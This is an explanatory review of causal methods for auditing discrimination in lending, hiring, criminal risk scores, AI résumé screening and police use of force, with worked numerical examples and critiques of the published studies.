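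The narrow intervals make the estimates look more certain than they are, because they account only for sampling error and assume that the causal graph is right. An unrecorded illness that affected both oxygen and the other measurements would invalidate the estimates. The path also includes arterial blood oxygen, a more accurate measure of the patient's condition, so the extra 7.4 hours in Boston could partly reflect real differences in oxygen levels as well as device error.

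### Mortgage denials in New York

*Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) estimated interventional effects from 89,465 applications for conventional home-purchase mortgages in New York State in 2022. Lenders denied 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of white applicants. The estimated total effect of race was 7.9 percentage points. Of this, 6.1 points ran through applicants' finances (debt relative to income, loan size relative to the property's value, income and credit score), and 1.9 points were direct (95% interval 0.1 to 3.6).

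The paper presents the 1.9 points as a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination, and its method as one that permits hidden common causes of finances and denial. The proof doesn't support this, because it assumes that the denial rate applicants *would* have if their finances were set to given values equals the rate among applicants who actually have those finances. The two rates differ when something unseen affects both finances and denial, as steady work did for the lender.

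The credit-score variable is a bigger problem. Public mortgage data contain no credit scores, so Rajamanickam inferred them from approved applicants' interest rates and from lenders' stated reasons for denying the others. The analysis therefore controls for a variable that the lending decisions under study helped produce, which could bias the estimated direct effect in either direction.

Rajamanickam also reports an E-value of 1.68, the smallest risk ratio that a hidden factor would need with both race and denial to explain away the direct effect. By a rough calculation, a risk ratio of about 1.1 would bring the lower end of the interval to zero. That is a weak association, so the evidence for any direct effect in these data is fragile.

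### Bounds for a recidivism score

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) analyses data in which African American defendants were 25.4 percentage points more likely than others to score above 5. It examines how much of this gap was a direct effect of race, how much was an indirect effect through the charge and prior record, and how much came from common causes of race and the score.

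Rho and colleagues used an algorithm to find the causal graphs that fit the data, then used background knowledge to narrow these to one. They sampled 4,000 possible models with hidden causes and reported the central 95% of the resulting estimates. The interval for the direct effect of being over 30 ran from about −24 points to zero, and the interval for the indirect effect of being male ran from about −6 to +17 points.

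For race, the direct and indirect effects were exactly zero, and common causes accounted for 23.5 to 27.7 points. The zeros follow from the chosen graph, which has no causal path from race to the score, so any sample would have produced them. Yet the paper's introductory diagram has an arrow from race to prior record, because judges may treat the same behaviour more harshly depending on race. If that arrow belongs in the graph, part of the 25 points is an indirect effect. Rho and colleagues argue that an audit should still treat the part from common causes as unfair.

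Two analyses in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) show how much the choice of graph can matter. In US census data, women were about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income. With education as a confounder and working hours as a mediator, the direct effect of gender was about 16 points. The second analysis used household relationship and native country as confounders, and hours and occupation as mediators. It found a direct effect of −0.5 points out of a 17-point gap, and the paper concluded that there was no substantial discrimination. It is hard to see how household relationship could be a common cause of gender and income, and treating it as a mediator would move its contribution into the effect of gender.

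### Can anyone switch race and hold the rest fixed?

All these effects compare a person with the same person in another group. The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin argued that a cause must be something one could manipulate, at least in principle, and nobody can assign an applicant a different race.

Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist, raised a more fundamental objection in a 2019 law review article. She argued that social facts such as a person's schooling, neighbourhood and treatment by the police are part of what makes race the category it is, so race is not an isolated trait. Someone who imagines changing a person's race while holding everything else fixed therefore removes much of what race means, and has to rely on an unstated theory of race to decide what "everything else" includes.

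Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu extended the argument to causal graphs in 2020. An arrow from sex to another variable implies that the two are separate and that sex affects the other. But if expectations about which subjects suit women are part of what it is to be a woman in a given society, choice of department at Berkeley was not simply a later effect of sex. The graph would then not clearly separate direct from indirect effects.

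This objection is strongest against natural effects that involve changes far back in someone's life. An auditor may have to imagine different parents, schools and employers to say what tier a Black applicant would have had as a white person. The objection is weaker when the auditor asks whether a loan officer would have made a different decision if the file had a different name on it.

For this reason, a 2011 article by James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed studying perceived race. The cause is then the decision-maker's belief about the applicant's race, which an experimenter can change by changing a name or photograph. An audit can legitimately control for anything settled before the decision-maker first forms that belief, but anything later may already be affected by it.

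For the lender, how this rule applies depends on how much of the process is audited. If officers first learn an applicant's race at the interview, after the tier is set, an audit of the officers can hold the tier constant. An audit of the whole process can't, because someone or something that helps set the tier has already responded to race by the time it is set.

*Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* lists race on job applications among the better-defined interventions, but notes that some scholars still find the meaning of discrimination in such studies ambiguous. For example, a name can suggest class or religion as well as race.

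### How far would the gap close?

Another reply is to stop trying to estimate the effect of race. VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *Rejoinder*, explain that they aimed to interpret regressions causally without imagining any change to race itself. The auditor treats the gap as an observed difference between two groups and asks how much of it would remain if someone equalised a mediator between them.

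Suppose the lender assigned each group B applicant a tier drawn at random from group A's tiers. If the records are a reliable guide, approval in group B would rise from 47.7% to 55.5%, closing 7.8 points of the gap. John Jackson and Tyler VanderWeele formalised this intervention in 2018. In Ian Lundberg's 2024 version, both groups draw from the tiers of all applicants, which closes 7.9 points.

These are the same figures as before, but they now require assumptions only about the tier, not about what it would mean for an applicant to have another race. Unseen information is still a problem. With the hidden differences in steady work, equalising the tiers would close only 5.8 points, but the auditor would still report 7.8. As before, the calculation also assumes that approval rates within tiers would stay the same.

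Yu and Elwert (2023), in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, found that random equalisation mixes two changes, because it equalises the groups' shares and also scrambles who gets what within the disadvantaged group. They separate these. Let D be 1 for the upper tier, and let τ be how much that tier would raise a given applicant's chance of approval. The subscripts a and b refer to the groups, and Y⁰ is the outcome in the lower tier:

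gap = [Eₐ(Y⁰) − E_b(Y⁰)] + E_b(τ)[Eₐ(D) − E_b(D)] + Eₐ(D)[Eₐ(τ) − E_b(τ)] + [Covₐ(D, τ) − Cov_b(D, τ)]

The split has four terms. For the lender, the gap would be 4.0 points if everyone were in the lower tier. Different shares in the upper tier add 7.8 points, different average benefits from that tier add 0.5, and selection adds 0, provided that there is no unmeasured confounding.

Earlier decompositions had no selection part, but selection alone can create a gap in approval rates. Suppose half of each group is in the upper tier, which would raise the chance of approval by 60 points for half of each group's members and by 20 points for the other half. In group A, the upper tier goes only to those who gain 60 points, while in group B it goes to people at random. The upper tier then adds 30 points to group A's approval rate and 20 to group B's, even though the groups have equal shares in the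 upper tier and the same average benefit across all their members.

Yu and Elwert also give a conditional version, which equalises the mediator only among people who share chosen characteristics. An auditor can use it to reintroduce a reference qualification. At the lender where half of each group would repay, giving group B's good risks the same tiers as group A's good risks would close 15.6 points of the 20.6-point gap between them. Those 15.6 points are the systemic part at group B's approval rates. The lender could not make this change directly, because it doesn't yet know who will repay when it assigns the tiers.

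## Which pathways should count as unfair?

An auditor who could measure every path from group membership to a loan decision would still have to choose which paths to count as unfair. If one group has lower incomes, a lender that considers income will refuse more of that group's members, and many people would excuse that disparity, but fewer would excuse it if it came from using applicants' postcodes. Researchers have proposed several ways to specify these choices, but most of them work poorly when the variable on the path is a rating that the audited system produced.

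### Variables that excuse a gap

The simplest criteria specify which variables can excuse a disparity, without considering causes. One is conditional statistical parity, which Sam Corbett-Davies and co-authors proposed in 2017. It is the same conditional demographic parity test that the two-tier lender passed earlier, but it conditions only on a few "legitimate" factors, such as a defendant's number of prior convictions.

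Faisal Kamiran, Indrė Žliobaitė and Toon Calders had already expressed the idea as a subtraction in 2013. They pick an explanatory variable and give everyone with the same value of it the same chance of approval, the average of the two groups' approval rates at that value. They subtract the gap that remains under this rule, which they count as explained, from the total gap and call the rest illegal discrimination. For the lender with the 12.3-point gap, the tier explains 7.9 points and leaves 4.4. The calculation is Kitagawa's averaged decomposition, with the added judgment that the unexplained part is illegal. Any disparity that the lender's own model introduced through the tier is counted as explained and therefore excused.

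Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, moved the labels onto a causal graph. A resolving variable is one that group membership influences in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if at least one causal path from group to decision passes through no resolving variable. A proxy variable is a consequence of group membership, such as a name, that the analyst thinks should not affect the decision. The test for a proxy V is whether changing it by hand changes the distribution of decisions R:

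P(R | do(V = v)) = P(R | do(V = v′)) for all v and v′

Here do(V = v) means setting the proxy to v and leaving its causes alone.

An analyst who looks for resolving variables treats every path as suspect unless it contains a resolving variable, while one who looks for proxies accepts every path unless it contains a proxy. An employer's rating that nobody has labelled as either would therefore fail the first test and pass the second.

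### One rating, two paths

Suppose an employer promotes people based on a rating, and the rating depends partly on a skill. The graph has two paths: group → rating → decision, and group → skill → rating → decision.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the skill | 60% | 50% |
| Rated high, with the skill | 80% | 65% |
| Rated high, without the skill | 30% | 15% |
| Rated high, all | 60% | 40% |
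| Promoted, if rated high | 50% | 50% |
| Promoted, if rated low | 10% | 10% |
| Promoted, all | 34% | 26% |

The gap in promotions is 8 points. If managers rated group B by the standard they use for group A, 55% of group B would get a high rating and 32% would get a promotion. So 6 points run straight from group to rating, and the other 2 run through skill. (The order of the two changes doesn't matter here, because the skill adds 50 points to the chance of a high rating in both groups.)

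| The analyst's labels | Points that count as unfair |
|---|---|
| The rating is resolving | 0 |
| Skill is resolving, the rating is not | 6 |
| Nothing is resolving, or the rating is a proxy | 8 |

Both paths pass through the rating, so how we label the rating determines whether both count as fair. Under the usual rule, as Binkyte and colleagues state it, a path is acceptable if any variable on it is an explaining variable (their term for a resolving one). Calling the rating an explaining variable therefore excuses 6 points that have nothing to do with skill.

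Calling the rating a proxy is the opposite mistake. To pass the proxy test, the employer would have to make promotions insensitive to the rating, and would lose the rating's information about skill.

The analyst has to label the rating's causes instead. One way is to draw the rating as two variables, a part that reflects skill and a part that managers add or subtract because of group membership. As with the two companies that had identical records, this requires a measure of skill from outside the rating. Without one, the auditor can't tell that 15 points of the 20-point gap in high ratings come from managers marking people down and 5 from differences in skill.

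One could also dispute whether skill counts as fair. If the employer gave group A more training, it also caused the last 2 points, and the unfair total returns to 8.

### Forbidding paths

Kilbertus and colleagues grant that judging every path separately would be more complete, but call it "tedious in practice". Nabi and Shpitser (2017) do take this approach in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*. They define discrimination as an effect along forbidden paths, and fit a prediction model by maximum likelihood while keeping that effect between two chosen bounds. The fitted model describes a hypothetical "fair world" that stays close to the real data.

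They tried this on Florida records of Black and white defendants whom COMPAS had scored, predicting who would reoffend. They forbade the direct path from race and allowed the path through prior convictions. Without a constraint, the direct effect multiplied the odds of predicted reoffending by 1.3 for Black defendants. Holding that ratio between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while deleting race lowered it to 64.0%.

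The loss looks modest, but it depends on the decision to allow the pathway through prior convictions. Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, point out that police patrol some neighbourhoods much more heavily than others, which affects both a person's prior arrests and the chance that a new offence is recorded. On that view, the pathway through prior convictions should also have been forbidden. The uneven policing also means that a perfect predictor of recorded reoffending would reproduce the unfairness, even though its error rates would be equal across groups.

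An auditor can easily forbid the wrong path, even in a small graph. Nabi and Shpitser give the example of a construction agency where, in their view, a strength test may legitimately affect hiring but gender itself and an applicant's number of children may not. The formula they then propose to constrain is the effect of gender through the strength test, the path they had just called reasonable. This is presumably a slip, but software that implemented the formula would remove the permitted effect and leave the forbidden ones in place.

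### Correcting the rating

Nabi and Shpitser's method also discards information about individuals. A person's recorded rating comes from the unfair world, so the model averages over the ratings that person might have had.

In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) correct the rating instead. Silvia Chiappa published a later version under the same title in 2019. Their criterion calls a decision fair to a person if it matches the decision that person would have received if their group membership had differed only along the unfair paths. In the linear grading model from earlier, the correction subtracts the marking-down, dG, from the rating and keeps all the rating's information about merit. In the promotion example, the corresponding correction raises group B's high ratings from 40% to 55% and leaves the 2-point gap due to skill.

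Keeping the information helps accuracy. For predicting high incomes from US census data, Chiappa and Gillam report 72% accuracy for Nabi and Shpitser's method. Their own method reached 79% at one stage of training but fell to 74% with more training. Both methods treated the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status as unfair.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of d. Chiappa and Gillam warn that if the assumed model doesn't match how the data arose, the result will most likely not be fair. An auditor with no outside measure of skill has no estimate of d to subtract, so the method can correct a known bias in a rating but can't detect an unknown one.

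### Business necessity

US disparate impact law lets an employer defend a practice that hurts one group if the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. In 2018, Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim split an observed gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts, where the spurious part comes from common causes. Drago Plečko and Bareinboim later added a business-necessity set, a list of variables through which the analyst permits a disparity. The direct part and any part carried by a variable outside the set must then be zero.

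A common cause can also go into the set, and whether it does can matter far more than any estimate of the other paths. In the census analysis where Berarducci and colleagues treated household relationship as a common cause, it accounted for 16.9 points of the 17.4-point gender gap in low incomes, while occupation accounted for 0.8 and working hours for 0.3.

Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, ask how a variable should get onto such a list. They imagine a regulator who certifies a bank's lending software. The bank may ask for a variable such as salary to be "allowed", under these conditions:

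- The bank must show business necessity and support it with data, for instance by showing that without salary its decisions would be so poor that it would stop lending.
- It must disclose every input and how it computes each one. Otherwise a bank could convert salaries into internal units and hide the applicant's sex in the last digit.
- The inputs that are not allowed must reveal almost nothing about race, sex or other sensitive attributes, either by themselves or beyond what the allowed variables already reveal.
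- With the allowed variables fixed, changing the sensitive attributes must not change the decision for any applicant. An equal average is not enough.

The regulator makes the final choice, and Chockler and Halpern expect lawsuits over it.

The first condition is weak protection against a biased rating. In the promotion example, 80% of highly rated people in group A have the skill, and so do 81% in group B. Among people with low ratings, the shares are 30% and 29%. The employer could truthfully report that its rating predicts skill well, and equally well for both groups, even though managers mark group B down by 15 points at every level of skill. This penalty happens to offset the group's lower average skill, so this check does not detect it. To find it, a regulator would need to compare the ratings of equally skilled people.

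Allowing a variable can also make a fair system look unfair. Chockler and Halpern describe a bank whose model records low salaries and low impulsivity for women, and high values of both for men. The bank approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity, so it approves everybody. Suppose the regulator allows salary and holds it at the low value for a woman. Changing her sex to male then makes impulsivity high, so the bank refuses the loan and the system fails the audit. The same thing happened in the earlier example of an employer that corrected for its own biased grades, because holding one of two offsetting effects constant leaves nothing to cancel the other.

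### Résumés with known causes

In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) applied the business-necessity split to AI models that score job applicants. They built 60,884 synthetic résumés for five occupations. They drew realistic combinations of sex, race, age, state and education from a national census survey, years of experience from a household panel, and names from public name records. Earlier tests had usually inserted a name into an otherwise fixed résumé, which breaks the ordinary links between group membership and qualifications.

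The mediators fall into two sets. Education and experience make up the business-necessity set B, and name and home state make up the proxy set R, which the paper associates with redlining, the practice of using places as stand-ins for race. Write μ(b, r) for the average score when applicants count as men on the direct path, have the qualifications typical of sex b, and have the names and addresses typical of sex r. Leaving aside influences between the two sets, the effect through qualifications is:

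BIE = ½ [μ(m, m) − μ(f, m)] + ½ [μ(m, f) − μ(f, f)]

The effect through proxies, RIE, is defined the same way with the roles of b and r swapped. Each of the two effects is an average over the two possible orders of change, and they add up to the full indirect effect.

The models scored each résumé from 0 to 100 against a job description. Four read text (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite) and four read images of the résumés (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2-8B, GPT-4o and again Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite). They date from 2023 to 2025, so the counts may not carry over to current models. With three résumé formats and separate analyses for sex and race, there were 120 cases:

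| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct effect, although the résumé had no photo or stated sex or race | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects that cancel, leaving a total near zero | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

An audit that measured only the total effect would have cleared the six cases with cancelling effects. In the 53 mixed cases, it could not have shown the employer how much of the disparity had a possible legal defence. Adding a profile photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

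The smaller counts are unreliable. "Near zero" means only that a 95% interval included zero, and with 120 cases and several effects in each, a few patterns will appear by chance.

The 49 direct effects are also hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues generated the résumé text from the recorded attributes by fixed rules, and they attribute the direct effects to models inferring sex or race from details such as names. But a model that infers sex from a first name is using the name, which their graph puts on the proxy path. The estimates may show a direct effect because the analysis merged variables with many categories, probably including first names, into broader classes, which discarded some of the information the models could read. An auditor who moved these effects to the proxy path would still call them unfair, but would probably count more cases with proxy effects.

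The qualifications path also reflects discrimination, because the experience data come from real careers shaped by past hiring discrimination of the kind that Bohren and her co-authors found in their field experiment. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their division of the variables is one of several options and that the choice is normative.

### A choice that data cannot make

Nearly everyone who works on these criteria concedes that the criteria themselves don't determine which pathways are unfair. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) leaves that choice to ethical standards and the setting. In Chiappa and Isaac's view, whether the pathway through department choice at Berkeley is unfair depends on whether only the college is responsible or society is as well.

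Even after the analyst has chosen the labels, the data may not settle whether a system complies. Kilbertus and colleagues construct two worlds with identical records. In one, the best predictor uses only a resolving variable. In the other, it uses group membership directly and happens to give every person the same score. The first has no unresolved discrimination and the second does, yet no statistic computed from the records can distinguish them. (An auditor who can inspect the predictor's inputs can, which is a good argument for requiring access.)

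This objection defeats any claim that path-specific methods are neutral, but it doesn't favour the alternatives, which also rest on moral choices. Reporting the raw gap treats every path as unfair, and controlling for the rating treats every path through it as fair. These choices are harder to challenge when they are implicit in the regression controls than when the auditor lists the paths considered unfair.

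### The Pareto objection

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) criticize the effects of designing policies to satisfy these criteria. They simulate a college with 100,000 applicants. Race affects educational opportunity, which affects both preparation and test scores, and the college sees only race and score. For each causal criterion, they find the best policy that satisfies it. In every case, another policy with the same number of places produces more graduates and admits more students from the disadvantaged group.

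They call such a policy strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that every decision-maker in a certain family prefers the same alternative. These decision-makers agree on how to rank applicants within each group and on whom it is worth admitting at all, but they weight diversity differently. Under mild conditions, the result holds for almost every possible population, and it covers path-specific fairness. This result does not mean that every applicant, or every group, is worse off under the fair policy, since some people admitted under it would lose their places under the alternative.

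Even more strangely, one version of path-specific fairness can force a college to admit applicants by a lottery in which everyone has the same chance. This version requires that for applicants with any given race and score, the admission rate would stay the same if their race were different along the forbidden path. Suppose high scorers in group A have the highest chance of admission, 90%. Their average chance as members of group B, with whatever scores they would have had there, must also be 90%. Since nobody's chance exceeds 90%, the average can be that high only if every score they might have had in group B carries a 90% chance. If they could have had any score there, everyone in group B has a 90% chance, and the same argument in reverse gives everyone in group A a 90% chance.

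The lottery result has exceptions. If race shifts everyone's score by the same constant, the college can satisfy the criterion by setting cutoffs that differ by that constant. Chiappa and Gillam's linear correction assumes this kind of shift. The proof also doesn't apply to versions of the criterion that compare broader sets of applicants, although policies that satisfy those versions are still usually dominated.

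The objection applies more strongly to designing a policy than to auditing one. An auditor can report that marking down accounts for 6 of the 8 points without demanding that every future policy set some causal effect to exactly zero. The general theorem also doesn't establish how large the loss is, and a small loss might be worth accepting.

The policies that do better in this comparison generally use race, either in predicting who will graduate or in setting cutoffs, and US universities have had little room to do that since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision. The comparison also assumes that the outcome is worth maximising. That may be reasonable for graduation, but an employer that maximised its own later performance ratings could entrench the bias in them. Someone who thinks it is wrong in itself to mark people down for their race may also be willing to see fewer students graduate if that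 stops it.

Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop the constraints and choose policies by their expected consequences, with any preference for diversity included in the objective. This still requires causal estimates, and someone has to decide how much each consequence is worth.

### Principal fairness

Imai and Jiang avoid labelling paths by asking about the effects of the decision instead of the effects of race. Their criterion, principal fairness, requires equal decision rates among people whom the decision would affect in the same way. With D for the decision, A for the protected attribute, and Y(1) and Y(0) for a person's outcomes with and without it:

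P(D | Y(1), Y(0), A) = P(D | Y(1), Y(0))

Principal fairness doesn't require imagining a person with a different race. It also differs from the causal criteria described above, because a rule that uses race directly can satisfy it and a rule that ignores race can violate it. It guarantees equal overall decision rates across groups if every group contains the same mix of types, but not if past discrimination has made the mix differ between groups.

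Suppose that in the promotion example everyone with the skill would succeed in the bigger job, and nobody else would. Among people who would succeed, the employer promotes 42% of group A and 36% of group B. Among the rest, it promotes 22% and 16%. The gap is 6 points in both cases, so principal fairness fails. The auditor would find the same gap by treating skill as resolving and the rating as not resolving, but can test principal fairness without deciding whether the rating is resolving.

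Under principal fairness, the auditor has to choose which outcome to use. Imai and Jiang note that a decision can be fair with respect to one outcome and unfair with respect to another. If "success" means a good review from the same managers, the employer has produced that variable as well. The Pareto result also covers principal fairness. Because the criterion takes people's types as given, it counts the 2 points that run through skill as fair, even if group B lacks the skill because the employer never trained its members.

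## What can be learned when the records hold only people the system selected or charged?

Police stop records leave out everyone whom officers saw but did not stop. An auditor who uses these records to compare how often officers used force on Black and white civilians has therefore conditioned on a police decision, even without adding any controls. If officers stop some people partly because of their race, this causes post-treatment bias, the error from conditioning on something that race has affected.

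An auditor who has controlled for job grade can drop that control and look at the whole process. This isn't possible when the records hold only people the system selected or charged, because the people needed to complete the comparison are missing.

### Four types of encounter

In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) use the encounter as their unit of analysis, defined as any occasion when an officer sees a civilian. They imagine replacing the civilian with someone of another race doing the same thing in the same place. Encounters then fall into four types: the officer would stop the civilian regardless of race, only if the civilian were a minority, only if the civilian were white, or not at all.

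Suppose officers encounter 1,000 minority and 1,000 white civilians in similar circumstances. In each group, 100 people are committing an assault, and officers stop all of them. Another 100 in each group are jaywalking, and officers stop only the minority jaywalkers. They stop no one else.

| | Minority civilians | White civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped for assault | 100 | 100 |
| Force used in those stops | 40 | 30 |
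| Stopped for jaywalking | 100 | 0 |
| Force used in those stops | 10 | 0 |
| Force as a share of recorded stops | 25% | 30% |
| Force per 1,000 encounters | 50 | 30 |

Officers treat minority civilians worse at both stages, but the records show less force per stop against them than against white civilians. Officers stop minority civilians for jaywalking without using force, which lowers the minority average. They don't stop white jaywalkers, so the records have no similar stops to lower the white average.

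Controlling for the suspected offence would help in this example. But in real encounters, an officer's suspicion or fear can affect both the stop and the use of force, and no form reliably records either. Knox and colleagues show that the bias can remain even if the auditor's controls make race as good as random across encounters.

### Correcting for the missing encounters

Let ρ be the share of recorded minority stops that officers would not have made if the civilian had been white. In the example, ρ is 0.5. For people in the minority stops, the average effect of race on force is then:

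effect = (minority force rate − white force rate) + ρ × white force rate

This gives −5 + 0.5 × 30 = 10 percentage points. The 200 minority stops led to 50 uses of force. If those civilians had been white, officers would have stopped only the 100 committing assault and used force on 30 of them.

The average effect over all 300 recorded stops is harder to find, because it also depends on what would have happened to the 100 white civilians if they had belonged to a minority. The records show 50 uses of force against minority civilians but don't list the offence, so we can't tell which type of stop they came from. If force was equally common in both types, it was used in 25% of the assault stops of minority civilians. If all 50 uses came from assault stops, the rate was 50%. The average effect therefore lies between 5 and 13.3 points (the true value is 10).

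These results need four assumptions:

- Officers never use force without recording a stop.
- They never stop a white civilian whom they would have let pass as a member of a minority.
- Force is at least as likely in the stops that officers would make regardless of race as in the discriminatory ones.
- Race is as good as random across encounters, given the controls.

The last assumption is the most doubtful, and Knox and colleagues don't defend it as realistic. They argue that studies of stop records already rely on it, and that those studies reach wrong conclusions even if it holds.

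### The New York stops

In 2019, the economist Roland Fryer published a study of police use of force that included about 5 million pedestrian stops in New York City from 2003 to 2013. He reported racial bias in lesser uses of force but none in shootings. Knox and colleagues re-analysed the New York stops using Fryer's main set of controls.

The value of ρ, the share of stops of minority civilians that officers would not have made had the person been white, had to come from outside the force data. An earlier study compared stops with the previous year's arrests by race, precinct and suspected crime. Its results implied that ρ was about 0.32 for Black civilians and 0.35 for Hispanic civilians. A second study found evidence of the suspected crime in 3.8% of stops of white people and 2.5% of stops of similar Black people. If the stops that officers would make regardless of race turn up evidence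 at the white rate, they can be at most 2.5/3.8, or 66%, of the stops of Black people, so ρ is at least 0.34. The agreement between the studies is reassuring, although neither observed the people officers did not stop.

| | Ignoring selection into stops | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Extra handcuffings per 1,000 stops, Black civilians | 3.9 | at least 15.5 |
| Extra handcuffings per 1,000 stops, Hispanic civilians | 0.4 | at least 13.0 |
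| Discriminatory handcuffings of Black and Hispanic civilians | about 10,000 | about 56,000 |
| Discriminatory share of all force against them | 10% | 39% |

The last row can be reconstructed from the 779,894 times officers used force on Black and Hispanic civilians. If we ignore selection, about 75,000 of these would not have happened had the civilians been white, which leaves about 705,000. But if a third of the stops would not have happened either, then a third of the remaining uses of force would not have happened. This adds about 232,000 cases, for a total of 307,000.

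Knox and colleagues have since corrected two errors. In an *Erratum* (2020), they lowered one figure in the text, the minimum number of extra cases per 1,000 stops of pushing Hispanic suspects against a wall, from 26 to 22. The estimate that ignores selection is 2.4. In *Corrigendum*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026) reported that a coding error had set ρ to 0.35 instead of 0.32 in the table of results for Black civilians. That table gave a lower bound of 16.6 for handcuffing, while the 15.5 above matches the intended ρ. Neither error affects the conclusions.

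In their re-analysis, Knox and colleagues also found a selection made by Fryer rather than by the police. To study serious force, Fryer had dropped every stop in which officers used only less serious force. In the analysis of batons and pepper spray, this removed 99.8% of uses of force from the data. Knox and colleagues put those stops back and counted them as cases without serious force.

### When someone else makes the next decision

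Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, published in final form in 2022, that selection need not invalidate such studies. They consider a prosecutor who reads a police report and decides whether to charge the person arrested. The officer saw the suspect's race before making the arrest, but the prosecutor learned it only afterwards. An audit of the prosecutor can therefore condition on the arrest, just as an audit of the loan officers could hold the tier constant if they learned an applicant's race only after the tier was set.

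Let M = 1 for people whom the police arrested. Let Z be the race that the prosecutor perceives, and Y(b) and Y(w) the charging decisions if the prosecutor perceives the person as Black or white. The second-stage effect is:

E[Y(b) − Y(w) | M = 1]

An experimenter could measure it by changing the stated race in the reports of people already under arrest. Without an experiment, the auditor needs an assumption that Gaebler and colleagues call subset ignorability:

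Y(z) ⊥ Z | X, M = 1

Among arrested people with the same recorded case features X, perceived race must be unrelated to how the prosecutor would respond to either race. Each kind of case must also occur in both groups. The auditor can then compare charging rates within each kind of case and average the differences, using the formula for the adjusted gap. This does not require fair arrests or even honest police reports. If an officer exaggerates a Black suspect's conduct, the effect belongs to the first stage, and a comparison of identical reports is designed to exclude it.

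Gaebler and colleagues also question whether any starting point avoids selection. An audit of everyone the police stopped conditions on the stop, and an audit of everyone an officer saw conditions on where the officer was patrolling, which may depend on the neighbourhood's racial makeup. This is the problem of the system's boundary again, so even Knox and colleagues' broader measure starts partway through a longer process.

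The method works in a simulation with favourable conditions. Officers discriminate in arrests and in their reports, and prosecutors then decide whether to charge based on race, criminal record and the report. An analysis that includes all three correctly estimates the prosecutors' discrimination, however biased the arrests are. Leaving out the report makes the estimate too low, because the arrested Black suspects were less often seen dealing drugs. The simulation's settings imply an error of only about 2 percentage points, against true effects of 20 to 40, but this small error depends on the report having a fairly small influence on charging.

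The real data cover felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. The paper's introduction reports about 20,000 arrests, but the race analysis uses 25,918 and the gender analysis uses 34,871. The controls include criminal history, the alleged offences, the time and place, and whether there was a weapon or body-camera footage.

| | Raw charging rates | Estimated second-stage effect (95% interval) |
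|---|---|---|
| Black compared with white | 51% and 50% | −0.8 points (−1.8 to +0.2) |
| Male compared with female | 51% and 45% | +2.5 points (+1.4 to +3.7) |

The race result is evidence against a large effect of race on charging in this county if the recorded features capture what prosecutors relied on, but they may not. Suppose strong witness evidence raises the chance of a charge by 40 percentage points, and officers arrest Black suspects on weaker evidence, so that strong witness evidence is 10 points less common for Black suspects in similar-looking cases. The true effect would be −0.8 + 4.0 = 3.2 points against Black suspects. Gaebler and colleagues would call this omitted-variable bias, and they recommend testing how sensitive the results are to it.

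### Does the assumption depend on luck?

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) responded to an early draft of that paper in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*. The draft suggested that worries about post-treatment bias might be misplaced, and that the formal results held whether there were one or two decision-makers. They consider the same second-stage effect as the draft, so a difference in definitions can't explain the disagreement.

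Suppose the auditor can't see which of the stops were for assault and which were for jaywalking. Subset ignorability requires that, if officers saw everyone stopped as a minority civilian, the people in the white stops and those in the minority stops would face the same average risk of force. But the risk would be 40% for the white stops, which are all assaults, and is 25% for the minority stops. If race is as good as random across encounters and officers make no white-only stops, the two risks can match only if officers use force on jaywalkers as readily as on people committing assault.

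If race isn't random across encounters, the two averages could also match by coincidence. Suppose assaults by minority civilians were more dangerous, so officers used force in 70% of them. The minority average would be (70 + 10)/2 = 40%, exactly the white figure. Knox and colleagues prove that, in general, subset ignorability holds only if the bias from selection exactly offsets the bias from such omitted differences. Any small change in the numbers would break the match, so they think no researcher should assume it.

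The proof damages the prosecutor study much less than it seems to. If prosecutors decide only from the file, two people with identical files face the same chance of a charge, whether or not an officer would have arrested them had their race been different. Among people with identical files, the two biases then "cancel" because each is zero, which follows from what the prosecutors knew and doesn't depend on luck.

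The objection is convincing for force used by the officer who made the stop. That officer saw the civilian, formed a suspicion and decided whether to use force, and a form completed afterwards can't reproduce what the officer knew. In the published version of their paper, Gaebler and colleagues accept that discrimination by a single decision-maker is hard to measure, and they specifically cite officers' use of force.

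### One set of stops, four answers

Part of the dispute does come from the parties measuring different things. Suppose that officers would have used force on 5% of the white jaywalkers if they had stopped them. The same encounters then give four answers:

| Quantity | Minority minus white, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gap in the recorded stops | −5 |
| Second-stage effect, if officers learned the civilian's race only after the stop | +8.3 |
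| Effect in the minority stops, including whether the stop would have happened | +10 |
| Effect over all 2,000 encounters | +2 |

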